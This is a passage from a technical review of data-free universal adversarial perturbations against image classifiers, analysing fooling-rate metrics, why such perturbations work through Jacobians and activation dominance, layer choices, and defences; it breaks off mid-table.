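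Most of the data-free methods use some photographs outside the search. GD-UAP, for example, uses them to check when to stop. TRM-UAP uses a similar check and has three settings that vary by network. Two control how many layers the loss includes, and the third balances positive activations against negative ones.

Lee and colleagues chose PSP-UAP's settings using ImageNet training images, which breaks their own strict definition of "data-free". For instance, they used 1,000 of these images to decide how far to rotate and rescale the artificial images.

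When Lee and colleagues weighted the artificial images using the same temperature for all networks, instead of choosing one for each, the average fooling rate fell from 89.95% to 89.49%. They don't give a similar comparison for the share of layers in the loss, which varies from 20% on Inception-v3 to 100% on AlexNet and the VGG networks.

Using photographs to choose the best of 64 saved patterns conveys at most six bits of information from them (2⁶ = 64), while each pattern has about 150,000 values. The photographs only help select a pattern that the search has already produced. Such checks therefore weaken the claim that an attacker needs no data much more than they weaken the claim that the pattern's content comes from the network.

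### What a fooling rate leaves out

A fooling rate doesn't determine how accurate the network is on perturbed images. Let a be its accuracy on clean images and F the fooling rate, and leave aside images whose label changes from wrong to right. Accuracy on the perturbed images then lies between

max(0, a − F) and min(a, 1 − F).

In the tests by Mopuri and colleagues, GoogLeNet labelled 69.74% of clean images correctly, and GD-UAP without noise had a fooling rate of 58.62%. Accuracy could therefore have fallen to 11% if the pattern changed as many correct labels as it could, or only to 41% if it changed wrong labels first. The true figure is probably nearer 41%, because images that a network mislabels tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where their labels change easily.

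The measure also treats all changes alike. Changing a network's answer from one breed of terrier to another counts the same as changing it from "terrier" to "theatre curtain". An experiment by Mopuri and colleagues on networks that estimate depth shows how much the size of a change can matter. They compared a pattern made with noise and a pattern made with photographs. The noise-made pattern was stronger by a measure that counts pixels with a nearly correct depth, with a generalized fooling rate of 47.6% against 24.3%. But the photograph-made pattern was about three times as damaging by squared relative error. It disturbed fewer pixels but caused severe errors in them, sometimes making the network miss a nearby object.

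The fooling rate also doesn't show which images resist. Zhang and colleagues computed five Cosine-UAP patterns on VGG-16, and each left the network's label unchanged for between 1,282 and 1,438 of 50,000 images. Any two patterns shared at least 1,028 of these resistant images. If each pattern had left a random set of images unchanged, two patterns would share fewer than 40. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges, high contrast or repeating patterns.

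### Changing the budget or the image

A larger budget raises the fooling rate quickly. On the four additional networks tested by Lee and colleagues, the white-box averages were:

| Method | Budget 8 | Budget 10 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP | 60.77% | 70.16% | 92.98% |
| PSP-UAP | 66.61% | 79.80% | 96.08% |

At a budget of 16, both methods change nearly every label, and the difference between them shrinks to 3 points. Comparing them at a budget of 10 is therefore more informative, and rates measured at different budgets do not belong in the same ranking.

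The patterns are also sensitive to image size. Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw-made pattern for VGG-16 changed 89.48% of labels on images 224 pixels square, the size used in the search, but only 54.13% on images 168 pixels square and 62.90% on images 336 pixels square. Randomly resizing the pattern during the search raised the last two rates to 64.34% and 71.51%, but lowered the rate at the original size by about 3 percentage points.

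Smoothing has a larger effect. Mopuri and colleagues applied a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but preserves strong edges, to images before passing them to GoogLeNet. The filter cut the fooling rate of GD-UAP with noise from 71.44% to 21.50% and that of the boundary-based pattern from 78.5% to 22.74%. It also reduced accuracy on clean images from 69.74% to 60.28%. The drop in both fooling rates suggests that patterns rely heavily on fine detail whether or not they are made with photographs.

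In the budget tests on MobileNet-v3, TRM-UAP's fooling rate fell from 79.71% to 73.07% when the budget rose from 8 to 10. Every pattern allowed at 8 is also allowed at 10, so the search at 10 must have missed a better pattern. A low fooling rate therefore does not establish that a network is robust, because the search may have failed to find a stronger pattern.

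## Why does a perturbation made without images work when added to one?

A data-free search maximizes the network's response to a pattern δ alone, but the fooling rate depends on how δ changes the response to a photograph. Let f(x) be the list of activations in some layer for input x. The search makes ‖f(δ)‖ large. To change the label of a photograph x, δ must produce a large difference between f(x + δ) and f(x), and this difference must change which class gets the highest score.

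In a linear network, f(x + δ) would equal f(x) + f(δ), so adding the perturbation δ to a photograph x would change the output by f(δ), the response that the search maximized. This doesn't hold in a network with ReLUs, because the photograph helps determine which units are active, and a unit that stays at zero blocks the perturbation's effect. A perturbation could therefore activate the network strongly by itself but have no effect when added to a photograph.

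### A toy network

A network with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Its first layer has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

Its second layer has one:

y = 0.1 × h₁ + h₂

Suppose the budget lets a pattern change each input by at most 1. The pattern (1, −1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so y = 2, the highest value that any allowed pattern can reach. The pattern (1, 1) excites the first layer just as strongly, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, but y is only 0.2. A search for the most exciting pattern would therefore choose (1, −1). Its effect depends on the image:

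| Image | y for the image | y after adding (1, −1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ReLU in h₂ outputs zero whenever a − b is negative. With the image (5, 0), a − b is already positive at 5, so the pattern's full effect reaches y. With (0, 5), the pattern raises a − b from −5 to −3, which is still below zero, so y doesn't change. With (2, 3), the pattern raises a − b from −1 to 1, and only the half of that rise above zero reaches y.

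The response to the pattern alone was 2, which matches the change for only one of the three images. The search still chose the better pattern, because (1, −1) raises y by 1 on average, while the rejected pattern, (1, 1), raises it by 0.2 for every image. A data-free search can work if patterns that excite the network more by themselves also tend to change its responses to photographs more, even if it can't predict the change for each photograph.

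Large networks make this easier because a pattern acts through many gates. Suppose a pattern excites 1,000 units equally, and each unit's gate has a one-half probability of being open for any given photograph. If the gates are independent, an average of 500 will be open, with a standard deviation of about 16, so nearly every photograph lets through about half of the pattern's effect. Gates in a real network aren't independent, but the example shows how they can weaken a pattern's effect without making it vary much between photographs.

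### How the change grows in VGG-16

Mopuri and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, using the GD-UAP search. At the last convolutional layer, they compared ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the size of the change in the response to an image when the pattern is added, with ‖f(δ)‖, the size of the response to the pattern alone. The two were strongly correlated but not equal. They concluded that the search relies on this correlation, and that local linearity doesn't explain why it works.

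The measurements come from a search that used only the pattern, and each was taken just before the pattern saturated. Because the pattern was near full strength every time, the correlation probably reflects how its values are arranged and not just how large they are. However, the evidence comes from one network and from patterns found by the same kind of search.

They also measured how the change develops through the network. At each layer they computed the relative change,

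‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

which is the size of the change divided by the size of the original response. It increased steadily from the shallow layers to the deep ones. It was larger still when the search had used Gaussian noise or photographs.

This growth helps explain why a photograph with values up to 255 doesn't overwhelm a pattern with values up to 10. Suppose, for illustration, that the relative change starts at 4% and grows by 30% at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. After the last layer it would be about 120%, so the change would be larger than the original response even though no single layer had amplified it dramatically.

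The relative change just before VGG-16's final layer, which computes the class scores, rises with the fooling rate:

| Perturbation | Relative change | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, pattern alone | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, Gaussian noise | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, training photographs | 3.169 | 77.77% |

Mopuri and colleagues averaged the relative change over 1,000 images and measured the fooling rate on all 50,000. The relative change for random noise, 0.06%, looks too small and may be a misprint, because a change of that size should almost never alter a label, yet noise altered 8.62% of them. The other three perturbations are in the expected order, but three cases can't establish a precise relationship. Nearly tripling the relative change, from 1.142 to 3.169, added only 15 percentage points to the fooling rate.

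The size of the change in activations also can't fully explain why labels change, because activations can grow without altering the ranking of the classes. The explanation also has to include the direction of the change.

### The directions a network amplifies most

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the input directions that change a hidden layer the most. They started from the fact that the perturbation is small. For a small enough δ,

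f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x) δ

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one activation changes as one pixel value changes. In the toy network, the Jacobian of y at the image (5, 0) is (1.1, −0.9). Multiplying it by the pattern (1, −1) gives 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, which is the true change.

For a single image, the pattern that changes the layer most is then the solution of

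maximize ‖J(x) δ‖_q, with ‖δ‖∞ = 10

Here q sets how much the measure of length favours large entries. At q = 2 it is ordinary length, and Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10. The solution is called a singular vector of the Jacobian, in a generalized sense that allows a limit on each pixel. To find a universal perturbation, they added up the same quantity over a batch of images x₁, x₂, and so on:

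maximize Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ) δ‖_q^q, with ‖δ‖∞ = 10

This is equivalent to stacking the images' Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding its leading singular vector.

They solved the problem with a version of the power method, which starts with any pattern and improves it by repeated multiplication. Each round multiplies the pattern by the stacked matrix, raises the size of every entry to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, and multiplies the result by the transposed matrix. It then sets each entry to one of the two limits, −10 or +10, according to its sign. Storing the matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the method uses automatic differentiation to compute the products without building the matrix.

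A small sample of images is enough to find directions that matter for most images. With 64 photographs, Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained patterns that changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. On VGG-19, 16 photographs were enough for 56%. Using a different batch in each round of the power method made almost no difference. If every image had its own most sensitive directions, patterns computed on so few images would fail on the rest. In the same comparison, the boundary-based search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed only about 20% of labels when given 128 photographs.

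### Why images would share these directions

The structure of the Jacobian suggests an explanation. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, with k layers and no pooling,

J(x) = G_k(x) W_k … G₂(x) W₂ G₁(x) W₁

where each W contains a layer's weights. Each G is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every shut one. The photograph affects only the gates, since the weights are the same for all photographs. A direction that the weights amplify strongly will therefore change the response to any photograph that leaves enough of the relevant gates open. This would also help explain the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that the shortest pushes across decision boundaries lie mostly in a small part of the space, since those pushes depend on the same weights.

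Without ReLUs, the Jacobian is the same for every image, so all images share the same leading directions. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) proved in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that for a stack of convolutional layers, the singular vectors that give these directions are waves of a single frequency, like regular stripes. A convolutional filter does the same thing at every position, so a layer changes a wave's strength and phase but not its frequency. The proof assumes that filters visit every position and that opposite edges of the image join up. When a layer skips positions, a few related frequencies combine.

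They then added single waves to the input images of ordinary networks, with their ReLUs in place. One wave changed around 40% of predictions on various architectures at a budget of 10, and around 70% at a budget of 20. On ImageNet, the most effective waves had medium frequencies. Networks without convolutional layers generally had no such sensitive frequencies, which suggests that the sensitivity comes partly from convolution.

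Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear argument may not hold well in deep networks. They also chose the wave by testing different frequencies on images and counting changed labels, so the theory explains why a wave could work but doesn't determine which one. Still, their result shows that a pattern can have a large effect on many photographs without being derived from any of them.

### Does GD-UAP's result contradict the Jacobian account?

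Mopuri and colleagues found that f(x + δ) − f(x) differs in size from f(δ) in VGG-16. They interpreted this as evidence that the network is not locally linear, which would undermine the approximation that Khrulkov and Oseledets rely on. But local linearity means that f(x + δ) − f(x) is close to J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian at the photograph x. The measurements don't rule this out, because f(δ) depends on the gates that are open when there is no photograph, and those can be quite different from the gates open at x.

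In the toy network, a linear approximation around an image can correctly predict the pattern's effect on that image even when the network's response to the pattern alone does not. For the image (0, 5), the Jacobian is (0.1, 0.1), and multiplying it by the pattern (1, −1) correctly predicts no change. The network is linear near this image, yet its response to the pattern alone is 2. The approximation fails for the image (2, 3), where the Jacobian also predicts no change but adding the pattern opens a gate and raises y by 1.

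This evidence therefore doesn't rule out the Jacobian account, but the account hasn't been shown to be accurate at a budget of 10. Showing that would require comparing J(x)δ with the actual change for many photographs. Khrulkov and Oseledets assumed that the approximation was good enough and didn't report such a comparison. Its accuracy probably depends on how many gates the pattern opens or shuts.

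Their other evidence is mixed. Within a network, layers with larger singular values often don't give higher fooling rates, though one might expect them to, since a singular value measures how much the leading direction changes a layer. On VGG-19, for example, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave a fooling rate of 60%, while one with a value of 3,064 gave 52%. This isn't decisive, because activations in different layers have different scales. Khrulkov and Oseledets argue that the expected relationship roughly holds between networks, with VGG-19 having the largest values and the highest fooling rate. But in all four layers for which they list values for both VGG-16 and VGG-19, VGG-16's are about 1.5 to 2 times as large.

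Their method also uses photographs to set the gates, whereas the original GD-UAP search uses the gates that the pattern itself opens. The Jacobian account can explain why one pattern works on many photographs, but explaining why a search can find such a pattern without photographs also requires the correlation that Mopuri and colleagues measured.

### When the pattern outweighs the photograph

The deep layers may respond to a perturbed photograph mainly as they would to the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing VGG-16's responses to a photograph, to the perturbation, and to the sum of the two. At each layer, they averaged each channel over all positions to get one list of numbers per input, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists.

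The response to the perturbed photograph was closer to the response to the clean photograph in the first few layers, but much closer to the response to the pattern in most layers, especially the deep ones. As the fooling rate rose during the search, the class scores for perturbed photographs also became more like those for the pattern and less like those for the clean photographs.

This fits the layer-by-layer growth that GD-UAP measured and adds the direction of the change, which those measurements lacked. If the change is larger than the photograph's own response and resembles the response to the pattern, the classifier will tend to give the photograph the same label as the pattern.

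Zhang and colleagues did most of this analysis with Cosine-UAP, which doesn't maximize activations. The pattern they studied most closely had a fooling rate that matches the one from their search with photographs. GD-UAP behaved in broadly the same way, but its pattern had less influence in the last few layers. They suggest this is because GD-UAP's optimization is spread over all the convolutional layers. The dominance account therefore applies to activation maximization too, though less strongly near the output.

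Zhang and colleagues tested whether dominance is enough to change labels. They replaced the usual objective with one that makes the scores for a perturbed image as similar as possible to the scores for the pattern alone. With training photographs, this objective changed 94.6% of VGG-16's labels, compared with 97.4% for the usual one. On ResNet-152 the rates were 80.2% and 90.2%. They preferred the usual objective because it did better overall, but optimizing only for dominance still changed the great majority of labels.

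### The brain coral problem

If the pattern controls the response, most perturbed photographs should receive the same label. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case on VGG-16, where 90.1% of perturbed photographs were classified as "brain coral", even though the search for the pattern had no target class. The classes that scored highest for the pattern alone were mostly the ones with the highest average scores for the perturbed photographs.

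Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed that a few labels dominate, and suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels. Only 50 of the 50,000 images became "brain coral", or 0.1%, the share expected if all 1,000 classes were equally likely. They also ran the search with photographs from only one class. Repeated runs with the same class usually gave the same dominant label, but a different class gave a different one.

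These results are evidence against the idea that "brain coral" fills most of the space. Its region could still be large in the direction of the pattern, where random noise would rarely point. That would be compatible with the dominance account, because a pattern that controls the deep layers would push many photographs in a similar direction.

Liu and colleagues made one pattern for VGG-16 by maximizing activations in the first 80% of its convolutional layers and another by maximizing activations in the last 20%. The network labelled the first pattern "theatre curtain" when shown it alone, and this was also the most common label for photographs perturbed with it. The network labelled the second pattern "obelisk", but the most common label for photographs perturbed with it was "brass".

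Liu and colleagues conclude that dominance disappears when the search uses only deep layers. Their lists of labels suggest that the deep-layer pattern still strongly influenced how perturbed photographs were labelled, even though its own top label wasn't the most common one. Five of the ten classes that score highest for this pattern (obelisk, brass, jigsaw puzzle, dome and mosque) are also among the ten most common labels for the perturbed photographs. For the shallow-layer pattern, only three classes appear in both lists: theatre curtain, shower curtain and spider web. Two random sets of ten classes out of 1,000 would share 0.1 on average.

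A perturbation may achieve a high fooling rate without a dominant label. In a few examples from Khrulkov and Oseledets, one VGG-19 pattern changed the predicted label for mashed potato to "flatworm", for a flagpole to "letter opener" and for a coffee mug to "candle". The new labels often had low probabilities, such as 26.5% for "flatworm", and when the original label survived, its probability often fell sharply. These few photographs can't show how common each label was overall, but in these cases the pattern seems to have disrupted the original prediction without forcing one particular replacement.

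### Evidence from concentrated activations

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured dominance in another way. They converted each layer's activations into proportions that add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the proportion belonging to unit j. Entropy is low when a few units account for most of the total and high when many units share it. In the shallow layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed photographs had similar entropies. In the deep layers, the entropy of perturbed photographs was clearly lower and close to that of the pattern alone. They found similar results in six other networks.

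They then trained the networks to resist this effect. For each clean photograph, they searched for a small change that lowered the entropy of a layer, and trained the network to label the altered photograph correctly. This training used no universal perturbations. Averaged over the seven networks, the share of photographs labeled as an attack's chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on perturbed photographs rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean ones fell by about 2 percentage points.

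This defence's success supports the idea that concentrated activations matter. However, training on any small, harmful change can make a network more robust, so the improvement may not come entirely from the entropy. Unlike data-free attacks, these attacks also used images and aimed at a chosen class.

### Why some photographs resist

Dominance could also explain why some photographs keep their labels under many different perturbations. Their strong edges or high contrast may excite the network's filters so much that the perturbation can't outweigh them.

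Resistance also carries over between networks. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of five networks and recorded which photographs resisted it:

| Two networks | Resistant photographs in each | Resistant in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 1,309 and 1,816 | 962 | 48 |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 4,745 and 4,890 | 2,749 | 464 |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 1,748 and 1,309 | 658 | 46 |

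The last column shows the overlaps expected if each network's resistant photographs were a random sample of the 50,000. The actual overlaps are 6 to 20 times larger, so resistance depends heavily on the photograph. Strong edges are a plausible reason, but Zhang and colleagues describe their inspection of the photographs as preliminary, and they didn't alter the edges or contrast to see whether resistance changed. Some photographs may also resist because the network was already very confident of their labels.

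### Weakening the pattern before it enters the network

If small changes grow from layer to layer, weakening the pattern at the start should prevent much of the damage. Mopuri and colleagues tested this by processing images before giving them to GoogLeNet. The bilateral filter described earlier cut GD-UAP's fooling rate by more than two-thirds. Other kinds of processing had smaller or more costly effects:

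| Processing | Accuracy on clean images | GD-UAP, pattern alone | GD-UAP, Gaussian noise | GD-UAP, photographs | Boundary-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% | 78.50% |
| JPEG, 75% quality | 67.50% | 35.66% | 51.22% | 61.38% | 42.62% |
| JPEG, 50% quality | 64.16% | 29.34% | 41.84% | 44.62% | 31.40% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12% | 25.80% | 35.62% | 32.66% | 32.78% |
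| Median smoothing | 51.78% | 35.08% | 46.98% | 43.96% | 37.02% |
| Eight brightness levels | 63.20% | 48.66% | 61.34% | 72.30% | 69.62% |

The last four columns are fooling rates. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. At 75% quality, it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points but lowered the fooling rates by 20 to 36 points. Fooling the network with these patterns evidently depends on the discarded detail much more than recognizing photographs does.

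Reducing each colour to eight brightness levels had less effect, lowering the fooling rates by only about 10 points. The levels are about 36 apart, and the pattern changes a pixel value by at most 10. A change of 10 moves roughly 28% of values to a different level, and each of those then changes by 36, so the average change stays about the same. A filter adds up many pixels, so it can still respond to a pattern that is preserved only on average.

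These tests show that the patterns depend on fine detail, but not how the network amplifies it. Both the Jacobian account and the dominance account predict that a weaker pattern will do less damage. A better test is to change how the network responds to small disturbances.

### Limiting amplification inside the network

One way to limit amplification is to replace the early layers with a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does. Mathematicians say that such a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Mopuri and colleagues tested a hybrid network that starts with a scattering transform and continues with ordinary trained layers. They compared it with VGG-13 and ResNet-18, which have similar accuracy:

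| Source network | Input during the search | Hybrid network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | pattern alone | 28.91% | 35.08% (ResNet-18) |
| VGG-13 | Gaussian noise | 30.96% | 39.14% (ResNet-18) |
| VGG-13 | photographs | 33.90% | 43.92% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-18 | pattern alone | 25.30% | 37.82% (VGG-13) |
| ResNet-18 | Gaussian noise | 27.82% | 44.70% (VGG-13) |
| ResNet-18 | photographs | 39.36% | 60.86% (VGG-13) |

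The hybrid network had a lower fooling rate in every case, by about 13 points on average. This would be expected if early amplification matters, but the hybrid network may also have been fooled less often partly because its early filters differ from those the patterns were made to excite. Mopuri and colleagues computed all the patterns on ordinary networks because computing gradients through the scattering transform was difficult. The hybrid network's trained layers can also still amplify whatever passes through the scattering transform.

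Khrulkov and Oseledets also proposed penalizing large Jacobians during training, but left the experiment for later. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses the size of the Jacobians to derive upper limits on how effective a universal perturbation can be. It also reports that the penalty made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while preserving their performance on clean images. This supports the Jacobian account more directly than smoothing does, because the penalty reduces the Jacobians themselves. The networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so the result may not carry over to networks such as VGG-16.

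### Repairing the most disturbed filters

If no pixel value changes by more than 10, a filter's weighted sum can't change by more than 10 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A perturbation can therefore disturb the filters with the largest sums of absolute weights most. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) ranked first-layer filters by this sum of absolute weights in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, where they also intervened on individual filters. The ranking agreed well with the disturbances they measured.

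They then added a universal perturbation to 1,000 photographs and removed its effect from the top half of the first-layer filters, leaving the other half disturbed. Accuracy returned almost to normal:

| Network | Clean images | Perturbed images | After repairing half the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

Repairing half of the first-layer filters restored about 95% of the lost accuracy. Repairing all of them would have restored all of it, since the perturbation can reach the deeper layers only through the first. The unrepaired filters still passed on a disturbance, but it caused few errors. How much a small initial change grows from layer to layer therefore depends on which filters the pattern disturbs.

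Borkar and colleagues made this perturbation with the boundary-based search, which uses photographs. But they also built a defence that worked against data-free patterns made by activation maximization. They inserted small trainable units into the network to restore the most vulnerable activations, and trained these units only on perturbations from the boundary-based search or mixtures of them. For Fast Feature Fool on CaffeNet, the defence raised accuracy on perturbed images from about 29% to about 88% of its clean level. For GD-UAP on ResNet-152, the rise was from about 45% to about 83%. These percentages are derived from scores that combine clean and perturbed images, on the assumption that the defence leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

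The Perturbation Rectifying Network, a defence that also learned from boundary-based perturbations, generalized less well. It tries to remove the pattern by repairing the image's pixels before the image reaches the classifier. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues on GoogLeNet, it reduced the fooling rate of the boundary-based pattern from 78.50% to 21.35%, but that of GD-UAP made with only noise fell less, from 71.44% to 46.60%. The comparison between the two defences suggests that patterns from different searches can differ in their pixels but disturb many of the same filters. It isn't conclusive, because the defences differ in other ways too.

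Repairing the vulnerable filters doesn't remove every harmful direction. Borkar and colleagues ran the boundary-based search again on a CaffeNet whose defence had been trained on earlier attacks of the same kind. With full access to the defence, the search still found a pattern that changed 42% of labels, compared with about 90% on the undefended network.

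## Which layers have to be over-activated?

GD-UAP raises activations in every convolutional layer, but a strong perturbation doesn't need all of them. Liu and colleagues obtained higher fooling rates by leaving deep layers out of the loss. They argue that shallow layers matter most because these layers respond to generic features that different networks share. In other experiments, the first layer alone or the middle layers worked best. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, which may be the source network, a retrained copy of it or a network trained separately.

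### The ratio of positive to negative values

TRM-UAP works with the values that a convolutional layer computes before the ReLU. It splits them into two lists. C₊ keeps the positive values and replaces the rest with zeros, and C₋ does the same for the negative values. C₊ is exactly what the ReLU outputs, so it is all that GD-UAP's loss depends on. TRM-UAP instead maximizes the ratio of the two lengths in each layer:

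‖C₊‖₂ / ‖C₋‖₂

Suppose a layer has three units with values of 3, −0.1 and −4. GD-UAP can increase only the first, because its loss has no gradient for inactive units. With the ratio, moving either negative value towards zero shortens C₋ and improves the objective. If a step takes the second unit from −0.1 to 0.1, it becomes active and joins C₊, so later steps can increase it further.

When the objective uses the logarithm of the ratio, a unit with a negative value c receives a push proportional to |c| / ‖C₋‖₂². The push is therefore strongest on the most negative units, although units just below zero are the most likely to become positive because they have very little distance to cover. In the example, the push is about 0.006 for the unit at −0.1 and 0.25 for the unit at −4.

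Simply scaling up the pattern also doesn't improve the ratio. In a network without bias terms, doubling the pattern doubles both the positive and negative values, which improves GD-UAP's loss but leaves the ratio unchanged. The search therefore has to change the balance between active and inactive units. This is strictly true only when the pattern is the sole input and both terms have the same weight.

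The full objective adds up the layers and gives each term its own cut-off:

maximize Σ log ‖C₊⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂ (layers 1 to l′) − α × Σ log ‖C₋⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂ (layers 1 to l″), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

Here i is the layer, l′ and l″ are the deepest layers included in the positive and negative sums, and α sets the weight of the negative sum. If l′ is the last convolutional layer and l″ is zero, the negative sum disappears, leaving GD-UAP's objective. So GD-UAP is a special case of TRM-UAP, apart from the curriculum of artificial images.

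Liu and colleagues use two cut-offs because the positive and negative terms differ in scale and behave differently from layer to layer. On VGG-19, separate cut-offs produced more total positive activation than a shared cut-off or no cut-off. However, their main experiments on VGG-19 use the same cut-off for both terms. If they chose that setting for its fooling rate, the perturbation that produced the most positive activation did not have the highest fooling rate.

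### How much does the negative term help?

To isolate the effect of the negative term, Liu and colleagues removed it and left the positive cut-off unchanged. They used ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet as source networks and tested the patterns on all five networks. Including the negative term raised the fooling rate by about 8 to 18 percentage points.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the negative term, because the version without it used a layer cut-off chosen for the full objective. PSP-UAP has no negative term, and Lee and colleagues found that it worked best with the first 65% of ResNet-152's layers, whereas TRM-UAP's positive sum includes only the first 30%. Maximizing only positive activations might therefore have worked better with more layers. The ablation also leaves out AlexNet and the VGG networks as sources, so it doesn't show how much the negative term helps in simpler networks.

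### Do shallow layers transfer better?

Liu and colleagues chose the cut-offs by varying the share of layers included in each sum in steps of 10%. The best setting always left out some layers, and it left out the most in the deepest networks. They conclude that shallow layers extract generic features, which let an attack transfer from one network to another.

But this search tested each pattern only on the network used to make it, so it doesn't measure transfer to other networks. It shows that including deep layers can weaken a white-box attack. One possible reason for the weakening is that each layer in the sum pushes the same small pattern in its own direction, so removing some layers leaves more of the budget for the rest. This could happen even if no two networks shared any features.

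TRM-UAP transferred better than GD-UAP in most of the tests. But it also differs from GD-UAP in its negative term and its artificial images, so we can't attribute the improvement to the cut-off alone.

Their other evidence comes from the two VGG-16 patterns described earlier, one made with the first 80% of the convolutional layers (about ten) and the other with the last 20% (about three). The two sets differ in size as well as depth, and the larger one extends well beyond the shallow layers, covering four of the network's five blocks. They also counted the labels that VGG-16 assigned but didn't measure transfer. A fairer test would compare patterns made with the first three layers and the last three, and try both on other networks.

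### Is there a rule for the cut-off?

Lee and colleagues chose the layers for PSP-UAP in the same way, using a version of the method without its image transformations or its weighting of difficult images. Liu and colleagues dropped none of the deep layers from the positive sum for AlexNet, 20% for the VGG networks, 40% for GoogLeNet and 70% for ResNet-152. The table converts these figures into shares kept, so that the two methods can be compared.

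| Network | TRM-UAP, positive sum | TRM-UAP, negative sum | α | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% | 1.0 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% | 1.3 | 55% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | – | 70% |
| DenseNet-121 | – | – | – | 90% |
| MobileNet-v3 | – | – | – | 90% |
| Inception-v3 | – | – | – | 20% |

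The only pattern common to both methods is that small, simple networks use all or most of their layers, while GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 do better with a substantially smaller share. The first column also suggests keeping a smaller share of layers in deeper networks, but PSP-UAP's shares don't follow that rule. PSP-UAP keeps 90% of DenseNet-121's roughly 120 convolutional layers but only 20% of Inception-v3's, although Inception-v3 has fewer. Nor does it keep a fixed number of layers, since it uses about 19 in Inception-v3 and nearly 100 in ResNet-152.

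Percentages of layers are also a poor measure of depth. ResNet-152 processes an image in four stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before, and 108 of its 151 convolutional layers are in the third stage. Cut-offs of 30% and 65% both fall inside that stage, so the two methods may differ less on ResNet-152 than the percentages suggest.

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) proposes that a network's features resemble those of other networks up to a particular layer and then diverge. If so, a better rule could be to target the layers before that point when an attack is meant to transfer. Applying this rule requires measuring how similar two layers are, and the result depends heavily on the measure used.

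### Exciting only the first layer

*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020) compared the layers of three networks with those of VGG-16. For each image, the researchers averaged all the channels in a layer into one map of where the layer was active, then compared it with the map from the VGG-16 layer of the same number. They used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

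| Layer | VGG-19 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-152 and VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fifth | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sixth | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first layers are the most alike, but similarity falls steeply afterwards partly because of how the layers are paired. The sixth layer, for example, is nearly halfway through VGG-16's convolutional layers but near the start of ResNet-152's. The ResNets also shrink the image much sooner. Because the maps average over channels, two layers can score high by being active in the same places, even if they detect different patterns.

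Hashemi and colleagues used this result to design an attack. They trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a universal perturbation, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Its loss combines the source network's classification error with the activation of the first layer:

L = −w × (classification loss) − (1 − w) × log ‖A₁(x + δ)‖₂

A₁ is the average of the first layer's channels for a perturbed photograph, and w sets the balance between the two goals. At w = 0 the generator only excites the first layer, and at w = 1 it only tries to cause errors. They tried six values of w, testing each pattern on its own source network:

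| w | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.52% | 8.29% | 7.24% | 4.04% | 7.02% |
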